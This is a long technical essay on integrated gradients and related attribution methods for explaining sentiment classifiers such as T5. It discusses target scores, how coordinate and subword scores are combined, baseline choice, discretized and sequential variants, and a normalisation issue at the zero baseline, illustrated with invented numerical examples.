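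In practice, the choice often depends on how much computation each method needs. An image with 10,000 pixels has far too many orders to try, whereas IG needs only its usual number of steps. This matters little for short reviews, since four words have only 16 combinations of present and absent. The two methods are also closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi cut each feature's change into many tiny steps and treat every step as a separate player, so that features arrive gradually and together instead of one at a time. They show that the Shapley values then approach the IG scores for a smooth function.

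Other uniqueness theorems avoid the restriction to a single path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only baseline method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Another of their theorems replaces proportionality with the requirement that if one feature's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere, its score per unit of change must be at least as large too. These two theorems don't presuppose a path, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) overstates its objection that every such theorem fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. But each theorem includes an axiom that Shapley values violate, so it will convince only people who already accept that axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method.

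Recent work has mostly moved on to the choice of path. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that, under their axioms, fixing the path also fixes how to divide the credit along it. The axioms don't determine which path to use, so the paper proposes choosing it by finding the most efficient way to move a whole collection of reference inputs onto the data. In the ideal case each input's path is again a straight line, so the result is IG with a baseline chosen for that input.

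### Classifiers that agree on every sentence

A more basic objection for text is that the axioms concern functions of all real vectors, but a language model normally receives only the vectors of actual tokens. Two networks count as equivalent under implementation invariance only if they also agree on all the vectors that don't correspond to any token.

One problem is that IG can explain two classifiers differently even though they agree on every possible review. The classifiers n × g and n¹⁰⁰ × g are an example. They always agree because n and g are either 0 or 1 in any review, and 1¹⁰⁰ is 1. For a review with both words and a baseline with neither, IG gives "not" 0.50 in the first classifier and 0.99 in the second, because it divides a product like this in proportion to the exponents, which are 100 and 1 in the second classifier. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both classifiers, because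 they use only the four combinations of the words that can occur.

Implementation invariance allows this result, since n × g and n¹⁰⁰ × g are different functions of real numbers. Training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, and two real classifiers with the same outputs may well get similar scores, but the axioms don't guarantee that they will. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that the zero vector they use as a baseline for text is not a valid input.

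"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" defends the axioms by arguing that a strange attribution can come from the data, the network or the attribution method, and that the axioms rule out artefacts of the method. On this view, the 0.99 reflects the behaviour of the second network, which responds differently at inputs between the words. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that the difference is an artefact of IG. It also gives IG an advantage over DeepLift, whose scores can differ between two networks that give the same output for every input.

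But evaluating the classifier at points between words is a choice built into the method, and a method that used only possible reviews would not have found the 0.99. The minimum function raises the same problem without involving text. IG and Shapley values both satisfy all the axioms in the table and explain the same function from the same baseline, so their disagreement can only come from the methods. The axioms also don't cover what happens to the label when somebody replaces a word, so a method can satisfy every one of them and still mislead a reader who uses its scores to decide which word to change.

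## From vector coordinates to word scores in a T5 model

The IG formula gives one score for each coordinate of the input vectors, so each token in T5-Base gets 768 scores. A reader usually sees only a sentence with coloured words. Producing that sentence requires choosing which output to explain, how to combine the scores, what to do with tokens that aren't words, and how to scale the colours. Each choice can change which word looks most important.

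There appears to be no published walk-through of IG on a T5 sentiment classifier. The closest is Seldon's tutorial *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, which uses DistilBERT, a small transformer trained on SST-2. The steps below are therefore general, and the numbers come from invented models, not from T5.

### The target score

Seldon's classifier has one output per label. T5 generates a word instead, so the natural target for integrated gradients is a score from the first decoder step. This could be the logit of "negative", its probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive".

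The earlier model with "dull" and "charming" can show the difference if it gets two separate logits and a third feature, s, which is 1 if the task prefix is present:

logit of "negative" = 3d + 8s

logit of "positive" = c + 8s

The prefix raises both logits by 8, because it makes the model answer with one of these two words. The difference between the logits is 3d − c, so the probability of "negative" over the two answers is still sigmoid(3d − c). If the input has all three features and the baseline has none, the IG scores are as follows:

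| Target score | "dull" | "charming" | Prefix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "negative" | +3 | 0 | +8 | +11 |
| Logit of "negative" minus logit of "positive" | +3 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Probability of "negative" | +0.571 | −0.190 | 0 | +0.381 |
| Log-probability of "negative" | +0.849 | −0.283 | 0 | +0.566 |

When the target is the logit of "negative", "charming" gets a score of 0 because in this model it raises the logit of "positive" instead. The prefix gets the highest score, although it favours neither answer. Using the "negative" logit minus the "positive" logit as the target solves both problems. This difference is above 0 exactly when T5 prefers "negative" to "positive". Because IG is linear, one can compute the scores for each logit separately and subtract them: (3, 0, 8) − (0, 1, 8) = (3, −1, 0).

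A target of this kind is called contrastive, because it is used to explain why the model chose one answer rather than another. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) credit the idea to Yin and Neubig (2022) in *Inseq*, which presents a software toolkit for explaining models that generate text. The toolkit's built-in version subtracts probabilities, not logits. In the two-answer model, this doubles the scores for the probability of "negative", to +1.142 and −0.381.

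There is little evidence that contrastive targets improve IG in practice. Sarti and colleagues studied a translation model that must choose "he" or "she" for a Turkish pronoun that can mean either. For 49 occupations, they compared the translations with "she" and "he" and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each occupation. The difference in the pronoun's probability correlated at −0.44. They count this as support for contrastive approaches, but the corresponding IG scores correlated at only 0.11 for the pronoun and 0.17 for the occupation, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

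Using a probability instead of a logit difference as the target can also change which of two words scores higher. Suppose one word raises the logit difference by 4 over the first half of the line from baseline to input, and another raises it by 5 over the second half. Their scores for the logit difference are +4 and +5. But the probability rises from 0.500 to 0.982 in the first half and can barely rise further in the second, so their scores for the probability are +0.482 and +0.018.

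Software libraries differ in which output they explain by default. The library described in *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) uses logits because converting them to probabilities makes each class's value depend on the others. Inseq uses the probability by default, as does Seldon's tutorial. Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial on movie reviews with a different kind of network, computes scores for the raw output but prints the probability beside them, so the scores don't explain the printed number. The logit difference seems the best default for explaining T5's label, while the probability is more useful to readers who want scores in percentage points.

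T5 assigns probabilities across its whole vocabulary. If the target were the full-vocabulary probability, the prefix could get a large positive score for moving probability from unrelated words to "negative" and "positive". Recomputing the probability over only these two answers removes that effect.

The calculation is also simplest if each label is a single token. According to Inseq's tutorial, a tokenizer might split "helpless" into two pieces and "helpful" into three, and how to contrast such words is still an open research problem. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using reserved tokens as labels. If an answer has several tokens, the decoder reads the earlier ones before it writes the next, so the earlier ones can get scores too. Sarti and colleagues show this with Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. When it answers "yes" to "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?", the "yes" helps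 to explain why the model stops there. With a single-token sentiment label, it is enough to explain the decoder's first step.

### One score per token

IG works on embeddings, so Captum has a version that computes scores at the embedding layer. Inseq runs Captum's IG code through its own interface. In Seldon's example, three sentences, each padded to 256 tokens, give 3 × 256 × 768 scores.

The next step is to reduce each token's 768 scores to one. The simplest method is to add them up. Another is to take the norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. An invented model with only three coordinates per token shows how much this matters:

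| Token | Coordinate scores | Sum | Mean | Norm | Share of all norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | +0.5, −0.1, +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.20 | 0.55 | 31% |
| "charming" | −0.3, −0.2, +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.13 | 0.37 | 21% |
| "film" | +0.6, −0.6, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 48% |
| Total | | +0.2 | +0.07 | 1.77 | 100% |

The target score rose by 0.2 from the baseline to the input. Only the summed word scores add up to this amount, so only they satisfy completeness. The norm can't be negative, so it doesn't show that "dull" raised the target score and "charming" lowered it. It also gives "film" the highest word score, even though the contributions of that word's coordinates cancel out.

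*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) adds up each token's coordinates, as do the tutorials from Seldon and Captum. *HCDIR* (2023), a study of hateful comments, averages them. Averaging keeps the signs of the scores and the ranking of the tokens, but in T5-Base it makes every score 768 times smaller, so anyone checking completeness has to multiply the scores by 768. Inseq takes the norm by default, then rescales the scores to add up to 1, as in the last column.

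The norm also depends on the choice of axes in the embedding space, which can change without affecting the classifier. Suppose that "film" moves by 1 along each of two coordinates, and that the average gradients are +0.6 and −0.6. The products are +0.6 and −0.6, with a norm of 0.85. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and undo the rotation in the first layer, the model's output is unchanged, but the word now moves only along one axis and the average gradient points only along the other. Both products are then 0, so the norm drops to 0, while the sum is 0 both before and after the rotation.

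The sum suits the attribution question better than the norm. Anyone who sees "film" in the brightest colour, as the norm displays it, will probably conclude that the word pushed the model towards its answer, which is false here. The norm is still useful because large scores that cancel may mean that the model responds strongly to a word in several ways, which a sum of 0 does not show.

Contrastive scores depend on whether norms are taken before or after subtraction. In the Turkish study, Sarti and colleagues took norms first. Subtracting two norms doesn't give the IG scores for the difference between two outputs, because linearity holds for the signed scores but not for their norms. This order may partly explain the weak correlations, although they didn't test this.

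### Word pieces, the task prefix and the end marker

A single word can still have several scores, because T5 splits less common words into several tokens. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) examined how tokenizers treat words with negative prefixes or suffixes, such as "uninteresting". T5 splits "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al", which gives the negative prefix its own token. It separated the affix correctly in about 75 per cent of the 2,089 negated words in their list, the best result among the tokenizers they compared. In the remaining words the affix has no token of its own, so IG can't score it separately.

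Adding up the scores of a word's tokens preserves completeness, just as adding up the coordinates does. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", with scores of +0.30, +0.02 and +0.04. The word's total is +0.36, so it contributed more than "dull", a single token with a score of +0.25. Interpreto's documentation page on integrated gradients lists the mean as the default way to combine tokens, though the library also offers the sum. The mean would give "unwatchable" only +0.12 and put "dull" ahead. For occupations with several tokens, Sarti and colleagues used only the first token's score, which works if that token accounts for most of the word's contribution but can otherwise miss it.

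Scores for whole words are easier to read, so Poché and colleagues make them the default. The scores of the pieces are still worth keeping. In this example, merging the pieces would hide that "un" accounts for nearly all of the word's score, which is useful information about how the model treats negation.

Other tokens don't correspond to any word in the review. Inseq's tutorial lists 13 input tokens for the sentence "Hello world, here's the Inseq library!", the last of which marks the end of the text. T5's input also has an end marker, and the pieces of "sst2 sentence:" come before the review. These tokens have embeddings, so IG scores them too unless the baseline contains the same tokens in the same places.

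Seldon's tutorial keeps the special markers in the baseline. Their embeddings then don't change along the line, so their scores are 0. T5's prefix could be treated the same way. The scores would then explain how the words of the review changed the output once the model had been given the sentiment task. If the prefix varied too, the scores would also have to explain why T5 is choosing between "negative" and "positive" at all.

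Either approach is legitimate, but computing scores for these tokens and then hiding them is likely to mislead. In the first row of the table of target scores, hiding the prefix would leave "dull" with +3 as the only visible contribution, although the total is +11. Jourdan and Poché note in *Interpreto attribution tutorial* that the library leaves out special tokens by default but has a setting that includes them. Checking completeness requires these tokens' scores, even if the final picture does not show them.

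### Scaling and colour

The last step turns the scores into colours. Captum's tutorial adds up each token's coordinates, then divides all the token scores by their norm. This makes the colours strong enough to see but discards the scale. For "dull" and "charming", dividing by the norm turns both the logit-difference scores and the probability scores into +0.949 and −0.316. The two coloured sentences would be identical, and neither pair would still add up to the change in its target score.

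The same would happen to scores of +0.003 and −0.001. A review that barely moved the model away from its baseline can look just as vivid as one that made its prediction certain. Seldon's colouring function has the same problem because it gives the strongest colour to the largest absolute score in each sentence. Comparing two reviews would require using the same scale for both or printing the numbers. Within a single sentence, scaling is mostly harmless as long as the reader doesn't interpret the colours as amounts.

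Seldon's scale does have the advantage of being symmetric around 0. Positive and negative scores of equal size get colours of equal strength, and a score of 0 falls in the middle. If the scale ran from the lowest score to the highest, a score of 0 could get a noticeable colour just because the highest score was further from 0 than the lowest.

The meaning of a colour also depends on the target. Seldon's tutorial uses the predicted label as the target. The model labels a sentence ending with "but i also kind of dislike you" as negative, so "dislike" has a positive score and "love" a negative one. Captum's tutorial always uses "positive" as the target, so a word that pushes the model towards "negative" gets a negative score, even when the model predicts "negative". *T5 for Hate Speech, Augmented Data and Ensemble* (2022) assigns the colours to classes, with red for words that contribute to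 hate speech and green for words that count against it. This is probably the clearest convention for a classifier with two labels, because the reader doesn't need to remember the target.

### Published uses on T5

Despite its title, the hate-speech paper applies IG to an older recurrent network, not to T5. Chen and colleagues applied it to T5-Sentinel, their T5-based detector of machine-written text. They used 100 steps and a baseline in which padding replaced every token.

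Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the model relied too much on punctuation. When they removed all punctuation from the texts, the model's ability to separate GPT-3.5's writing from the rest fell from 0.989 to 0.590, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the IG scores showed that many other tokens also contributed, including parts of clauses and repeated verbs. They conclude that the model had learned sentence structure, and that removing punctuation disrupts that structure.

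That explanation is plausible, but the IG scores are weak evidence for it. The paper prints five randomly chosen texts, all of which the model classified correctly. High scores for other tokens show that punctuation wasn't the only contributor, but they don't explain why removing it did so much damage. The display also shows scores only through brightness, with higher scores brighter, so it is hard to see which tokens counted against the label.

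The target score is also unclear. Chen and colleagues write it as L, a function of T5's output and the label. L usually stands for the training loss, which falls as the probability of the correct label rises. If L is the loss here, a positive score means that a token made the label less likely, unless the software reverses the sign. Chen and colleagues interpret bright tokens as contributing more to the prediction.

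Truong and colleagues used IG on Flan-T5-xxl, which has about 11 billion parameters, because they couldn't get the probabilities they needed from GPT-4. They used Inseq, with the probability as the target. In one task, the model judged whether a single word was positive, negative or neutral. The heatmaps, which colour each token by its score, showed high scores for negative affixes that turned a positive or neutral root into a negative word. Flan-T5 also labelled too many neutral words as negative, and Truong and colleagues suggest that the affixes could be the main cause.

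In a second task, the model had to classify words by whether they contained a negation at all. Truong and colleagues found no similar effect and no clear pattern in the scores, although one would expect the affixes to stand out even more here. Flan-T5 was nevertheless right about 92 per cent of the time. It was also right for 96 per cent of 330 words that appear to have a negative affix only because of how T5 splits them, so its answers clearly didn't depend on affixes alone. Most of its mistakes on these 330 were words like "unidirectional", where the tokenizer splits off "un" although the prefix is "uni".

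The missing pattern may reflect either the model or the method. The model may combine all the pieces of a word, as Truong and colleagues suggest, so that no single piece stands out. But if they kept Inseq's default norm, the heatmap scores would have had no signs, and an affix that raised the probability of the answer would look the same as one that lowered it. The positive result for sentiment has the same limitation, and the paper illustrates that result with selected examples instead of a count over all the words.

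These two studies are mainly of historical interest, since most research has moved to other models. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that encoder-decoder models are now largely confined to the T5 family because researchers prefer decoder-only models. Interpreto's attribution tools cover ordinary classifiers and decoder-only models, but not T5 in its text-to-text form. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, discusses feature attribution for T5, but one of its main examples is the Shapley-based TextGenSHAP.

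Recent applications of IG to text mostly do the same. *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to encoder models that detect attacks in network traffic, and combines the scores of each token's coordinates. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) uses Captum's implementation to score words in text classifiers. *IG-Lens* (2026) applies IG to decoder-only models, but divides the change in one output token's probability among the model's layers instead of the input words.

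*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) uses T5 only to write explanations. A different model classifies the email, and a small Flan-T5 turns the label and the ten highest-scoring tokens into a sentence or two. The scores come from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of the text. The paper uses LIME rather than IG partly because IG spread its scores over more tokens and LIME's scores matched intuitive signs of phishing. These are good reasons if the aim is a short and convincing explanation, but they concern convenience and plausibility. If a classifier really does use many tokens, its scores should be spread out.

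## The baseline and the path from it to the text

IG scores explain why the model's output for a review differs from its output for the baseline, so a different baseline can give different scores for the same review and classifier.

The scores for the invented classifier with "dull" and "charming", whose probability of "negative" is sigmoid(3d − c), depend heavily on the baseline. A review that contains "dull" but not "charming" is the input (1, 0), and its probability is 0.953. With the baseline (0, 0), the probability starts at 0.500, "dull" gets the whole rise of 0.453 and "charming" gets 0. Suppose instead that each word occurs in half of all reviews and the baseline is the average review, (0.5, 0.5). The probability there is 0.731, and the scores are +0.166 for "dull" and +0.055 for "charming". "Charming" gets a score even though it isn't in the review, because its value falls from 0.5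 in the baseline to 0 in the input. Both pairs of scores are correct, but the first explains why the output differs from that of a blank review and the second why it differs from that of the average review.

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared baselines on tabular data and found that the choice could dramatically change the quality of the attributions, and that no baseline was best in every case. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, warned that ambiguity about the baseline could seriously damage the credibility of IG, and proposed one meant to be as uninformative as possible. It is hard to say what an uninformative text input would be.

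### What can stand for a blank review

A black picture is a natural baseline for an image classifier because it is a valid input and people see it as empty. Text has no obvious equivalent. IG moves each token's vector along a line, so the baseline needs a vector at every position, and an empty string has none. The usual candidates are these:

| Baseline | What absence means | Whether T5 has seen it | Output at the baseline |
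|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vectors | No signal in any coordinate | No, since no token has this vector | Not necessarily neutral |
| Padding tokens | Positions with no text in them | Only where the attention ignored them | May vary with the number of positions |
| Mask tokens | Hidden words | T5 has no mask token, only a rough substitute | T5 may try to fill the gaps |
| Unknown tokens | Text outside the vocabulary | Probably seldom, and hardly ever in a row | Whatever the model makes of unreadable text |
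| Average embeddings | Words with no particular identity | No | Not necessarily the average output |
| A neutral sentence | A review with no praise or complaint | Yes, or text much like it | About 0.5, if someone selects the sentence for that |

Nobody appears to have published the label T5 gives at each of these baselines, so anyone who uses one has to run the model on it to find out. The label may also differ between copies of T5.

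Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector as the baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They say this is why the zero vector works even though it isn't valid text. The argument is plausible for the networks they studied, though they report no measurements of vector length. It also doesn't cover how the rest of the network responds to a whole sentence of zeros.

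Part of that response follows from T5's architecture. The released model's layers multiply their inputs by trained weights without adding constants, so zero inputs give zero outputs. If the baseline sets every vector to zero, including those of the prefix and the end marker, the encoder's output is also zero. The decoder then produces the same output for every review, regardless of length. That output isn't an answer to the sentiment task, because the model never received the prefix "sst2 sentence:". Keeping the prefix in the baseline avoids this. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise kept the start and end markers in the baseline for their translation model and zeroed only the other tokens.

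Padding tokens fill up short texts so that a computer can process texts of different lengths together. A model normally ignores these positions, but a padding baseline for IG has to leave them visible, or the words that replace them along the line couldn't contribute anything. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding vector is untrained and could lie close to a word with a definite meaning. That word would then get a low score just because it is close to the baseline. The objection applies less directly to T5, which uses its padding token to start the decoder's output and so trains the vector, though for a different purpose.

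Enguehard prefers the mask token as the baseline. Some language models are trained to predict hidden words from their context, with this token in place of the hidden words, so its vector should ideally be as close to one word as to any other. Enguehard concedes that a trained token seems an odd choice for an uninformative baseline. The mask still marks a place where a word belongs, but that may be the right way to represent a word's absence from a sentence.

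T5 has no single mask token. Its main pre-training task, described by Raffel and colleagues, removes about 15 per cent of the tokens from a text and replaces each run of missing tokens with its own sentinel, a special token that marks the gap. The decoder has to write out the missing text. A sentinel is therefore the closest thing T5 has to a mask, but a baseline made only of sentinels is unlike any input in that task, where some text always separates two gaps. T5 might also fill the gaps instead of giving a label. Replacing a single word with a sentinel produces an input much closer to those used in pre-training.

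### A mask trained to mean nothing

Training the model to recognise a blank input avoids the need to search for one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters. A diffusion language model learns to restore masked text instead of only predicting the next token. The standard form of this training gives each example a masking rate between 0 and 1 and masks every token with that probability, so the examples range from nearly intact sentences to nearly or completely masked ones.

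The mask vector therefore comes to represent "no information at this position", and a baseline made of masks is in-distribution, meaning it resembles the inputs the model was trained on. This is an advantage over models that have seen only a small share of each text masked. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the approach doesn't seem to sacrifice much performance.

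But a good baseline solves the problem only at the start of the path. A point halfway between the mask vector and the vector for "tedious" is neither a mask nor a word, and training with whole tokens masked doesn't prepare a model for it. The approach also doesn't help explain an existing T5 classifier unless someone retrains it.

### Whether the baseline's output should be neutral

Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output. They add that the baseline should contain no signal, because a low score alone isn't enough. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that the network gave it a score of zero for "elephant". If that picture were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect it.

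The rule that the baseline should score near 0 suits image classifiers with hundreds of labels, but not the probabilities of a two-label sentiment classifier. If the probability of "negative" is near 0, the model is nearly certain that the baseline is positive, so the baseline isn't neutral. The rule gives a sensible result if the score is instead the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive", because a score of 0 then means that each label has a probability of 0.5.

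Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the rule altogether. They studied models that recognise objects in images, including one that draws a box around each object. Given a black image, that model still outputs class scores and boxes with nonzero coordinates. Finding an input that makes every output zero is almost impossible, so they propose choosing the baseline by looking only at the input. Any input can serve as the baseline, as long as the explanation is presented as explaining the difference between two outputs.

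Cui and Fan nevertheless favour an all-zero image in practice, because zero is the natural starting point for pixel values. That reason doesn't hold for embeddings. They also criticise a rival method for starting from zeros in an intermediate layer, since nobody can say which image would produce them. The same criticism applies to zero embeddings, because no text produces them. By Cui and Fan's reasoning, the baseline for a sentiment classifier should probably be made of actual tokens.

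Hentschel (2026), in the working paper *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, takes nearly the opposite view and starts from the output. Hentschel argues that an explanation should account for the difference between the model's output and a neutral output, which by default is the average output over the data. Hentschel therefore uses a set of real examples whose outputs are close to that average. The paper develops this idea for Shapley values, and Hentschel notes that the same principle gives a baseline for IG.

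Averaging the inputs instead does not generally produce the average output. Suppose that half of all reviews contain only "dull" and the other half only "charming". The invented classifier gives them probabilities of 0.953 and 0.269, which average to 0.611, but it gives the average input, (0.5, 0.5), a probability of 0.731. A baseline of average embeddings has the same problem in any nonlinear model.

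To apply Hentschel's idea to sentiment, one could select a few dozen reviews with near-neutral outputs, run IG from each to the review being explained, and average the scores. By completeness, the averaged scores would sum to that review's output minus the average output for the selected reviews. Hentschel also allows a decision threshold as the neutral value. When most reviews are positive, using the average helps explain why a review seems more negative than most, while using the threshold helps explain why it is labelled "negative".

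The method may work less well for text than for the artificial regression and handwritten digits on which Hentschel demonstrates it. Many reviews near the threshold mix praise with complaints, so they aren't blank. They also differ in length, and IG pairs tokens by position, so the score of "tedious" would depend on which word was fourth in the other review. A single neutral sentence has the same problem. A lightly edited copy of the review would line up properly, but the scores would only show the effect of the edits.

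Hentschel seems closer to right about explaining a label. If the classifier already gives the baseline a 0.731 probability of being "negative", the scores can accurately account for the rise to 0.953 without explaining why the text is labelled "negative", because the baseline has the same label. Cui and Fan are right that such a baseline is permissible, but readers need to know its output to interpret the scores.

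Cui and Fan also propose judging explanations by attribution error, which is another name for the completeness gap. We can't use it to choose a baseline, because the gap is zero for every baseline when the integral is exact.

### Points between words

Whatever the baseline, the points on the line between it and the review generally don't correspond to words, so we may learn little from the gradients there about how the model processes text.

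Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren proposed a path that stays closer to real words in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*. Their method, Discretized IG, works backward from each word in the review towards a padding baseline:

1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
2. Select one of them as an anchor, which is a real word near which the next point should lie.
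3. Compare each coordinate of the anchor with the values at the review word and at the baseline. If it lies between them, keep it.
4. If it doesn't, replace it with a value slightly closer to the baseline than the review word's own.
5. Use the resulting vector as the next point on the path, then repeat from the anchor's neighbours.
6. At every point, multiply the gradient by the distance to the next point, and add up the products.

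Suppose "good" has the vector (4, 2), the baseline is (0, 0), the path has ten steps and the anchor is "nice", at (3, 2.5). The anchor's first coordinate, 3, lies between 0 and 4, so the method keeps it. The second, 2.5, lies outside the range from 0 to 2, so the method replaces it with 2 − 2/10 = 1.8. The next point is (3, 1.8), which is near "nice" but not on it.

The adjustment keeps every coordinate moving in one direction. The method's Greedy version selects the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and its MaxCount version selects the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range.

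Sanyal and Ren tested both versions on three language models and three sets of movie reviews. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 for IG to 0.227 for MaxCount. They then replaced the highest-scoring 20 per cent of the words with padding and measured the change in the logarithm of the predicted label's probability. The average change was −0.950 for IG and −1.259 for MaxCount, equivalent to the probability falling to about 39 and 28 per cent of its original value. The better version of Discretized IG beat IG on this measure for every combination of model and dataset except RoBERTa on the IMDB reviews.

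It is less clear that staying near words caused the improvement. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between the distance to the nearest word and the test result averaged only 0.32. For RoBERTa it was 0.00 on SST-2 and −0.68 on IMDB. Anchors chosen at random from the whole vocabulary also did surprisingly well. On IMDB with DistilBERT, they scored −0.834, compared with −0.446 for IG and −0.878 for the best version of the proper method. Being near a word may help, even one unrelated to the original, but most of the benefit could also have come from something else.

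Discretized IG keeps completeness and the other properties that all path methods share, but it loses symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. Two interchangeable coordinates with equal values in the review and in the baseline can have different values in the anchor word, so they do not stay equal along the path. Stretching one coordinate can also change which words are nearest, and therefore the path itself. The theorems that single out the straight line therefore do not apply to this method.

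In practice, adding steps also no longer shrinks the completeness gap. Each added step sends the path to another anchor, which changes the path itself. Sanyal and Ren found that the gap grew with the number of steps. They solve this by inserting midpoints between the existing points. Doing this three times cut the gap from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent, but the replacement test result worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181.

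*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) proposes another variant of the discretized approach for large language models. Any path that bends towards words loses the guarantees that depend on a straight line, regardless of how its points are spaced.

### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard objects that Discretized IG, like integrated gradients, moves all the words at once. The intermediate vectors may therefore form a sentence that means nothing, or something quite different from the review, even if each vector is close to a real word.

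Enguehard's alternative, Sequential IG, changes one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. The baseline for scoring "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film" is the same sentence with a mask in place of "tedious". The method runs ordinary IG along the straight line between the two sentences and adds up the coordinate scores for that word. It then does the same for every other word and divides all the scores by their norm.

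Completeness now holds for each word separately, so before the final division, a word's score equals the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. Enguehard doesn't discuss one consequence, which is that the word scores can be computed exactly without gradients, by running the model on both sentences and subtracting the outputs. Sequential IG with an exact integral is therefore a form of counterfactual substitution, with the mask as the replacement. The path only determines how the total is split among a word's coordinates.

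The method does not satisfy completeness for the sentence as a whole. In the earlier example n × g, where the output is 1 only if the review contains both "not" and "good", masking either word lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each word therefore gets a score of 1, and the scores sum to 2, although the output is only 1 higher than at a baseline with neither word. In Enguehard's test with BERT on SST-2, the average gap between the sum of the scores and the total change in output was 4.82 for Sequential IG and 0.304 for IG. Symmetry still holds among the coordinates of one word, but not in general.

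Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's tests with a mask baseline for all methods. These are the changes in the log-probability on SST-2, where a lower number is better:

| Method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −1.96 | −1.44 | −0.981 |
| Discretized IG | −1.69 | −0.824 | −0.777 |
| Sequential IG | −2.02 | −1.62 | −1.19 |

Sequential IG did best here and in most of the other comparisons, though IG was slightly ahead for DistilBERT on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. IG now beat Discretized IG for all three models. Enguehard also tried a padding baseline and found that IG did much better with the mask than with padding, while Sequential IG did about equally well with either. For ordinary IG, the choice of baseline may well matter more than whether the path passes near words.

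The scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than their differences suggest, because the results of such tests depend on which token replaces the removed words. Sequential IG measures the effect of masking a word, so it has an advantage in a test that masks words.

Sequential IG is also slow, because it repeats the whole calculation for every word. With BERT or RoBERTa, 2,000 of the longer IMDB reviews took about five days on one graphics processor. Enguehard suggests using fewer steps, and found that Sequential IG with 10 steps did better on SST-2 than IG with 250 steps, with about the same amount of computation for a sentence of 25 words. Direct subtraction would need only 26 runs of the model for such a sentence, and no gradients. For T5, a sentinel could replace the mask, and since only one word is missing at a time, the input would resemble the model's pre-training examples.

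### A difficulty with starting from zero in T5

The way T5 normalises its vectors creates another problem for the zero baseline. The following derivation is original and hasn't been tested on a trained model.

Each encoder block rescales its input before using it. Raffel and colleagues describe the operation as a simplified layer normalisation that only rescales the vector and adds no constant. The released code divides the vector v by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to its length, and multiplies each coordinate by a trained weight w:

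normalised v = w × v / √(q + ε)

Here q is the mean of the squared coordinates. The tiny constant ε, usually 0.000001, prevents division by zero.

On the line from a zero baseline, the vector at a fraction α of the way is αv, and the mean of its squared coordinates is α²q. The normalised vector is then

w × αv / √(α²q + ε)

Unless α is very small, ε makes almost no difference and α cancels out. With q = 1, the normalised vector reaches 71 per cent of its final size at α = 0.001, 99.5 per cent at 0.01 and 99.9 per cent at 0.02. With 50 equal steps, the first gradient is taken at α = 0.02, after nearly all of the change has happened.

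Suppose the target score simply grows in proportion to the normalised vector's size, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores should sum to 1, but the Riemann sum gives much less:

| Equal steps | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.003 |
| 300 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 |

The completeness check would reveal the error. The usual remedy is to add steps, but here that would take thousands. Uneven spacing helps if the points lie close enough to zero. Captum's default of 50 Gauss–Legendre points gives 1.08 in this example, because the first point is at about 0.0006. If the embeddings were ten times longer, the change would happen even closer to zero, and the same 50 points would give only 0.08.

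A real T5 model should be affected less than this. Each block also carries the unnormalised vector past the normalisation and adds it to the block's result. The unnormalised vector grows steadily with α, so the mixture that reaches later layers keeps changing along the whole line, and IG can capture that change with an ordinary number of steps. It can still miss the part of the output that depends on the first self-attention layer switching on near zero. Someone with a trained model could measure that part by running the model at α = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and comparing the outputs.

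The error also affects individual words, because T5 normalises each token's vector separately. Beyond the first hundredth of the line, lengthening a word's vector no longer changes the input to the first self-attention layer. The word's 768 coordinate scores through that layer therefore sum to almost 0, however much the word contributed, but their norm can still be large.

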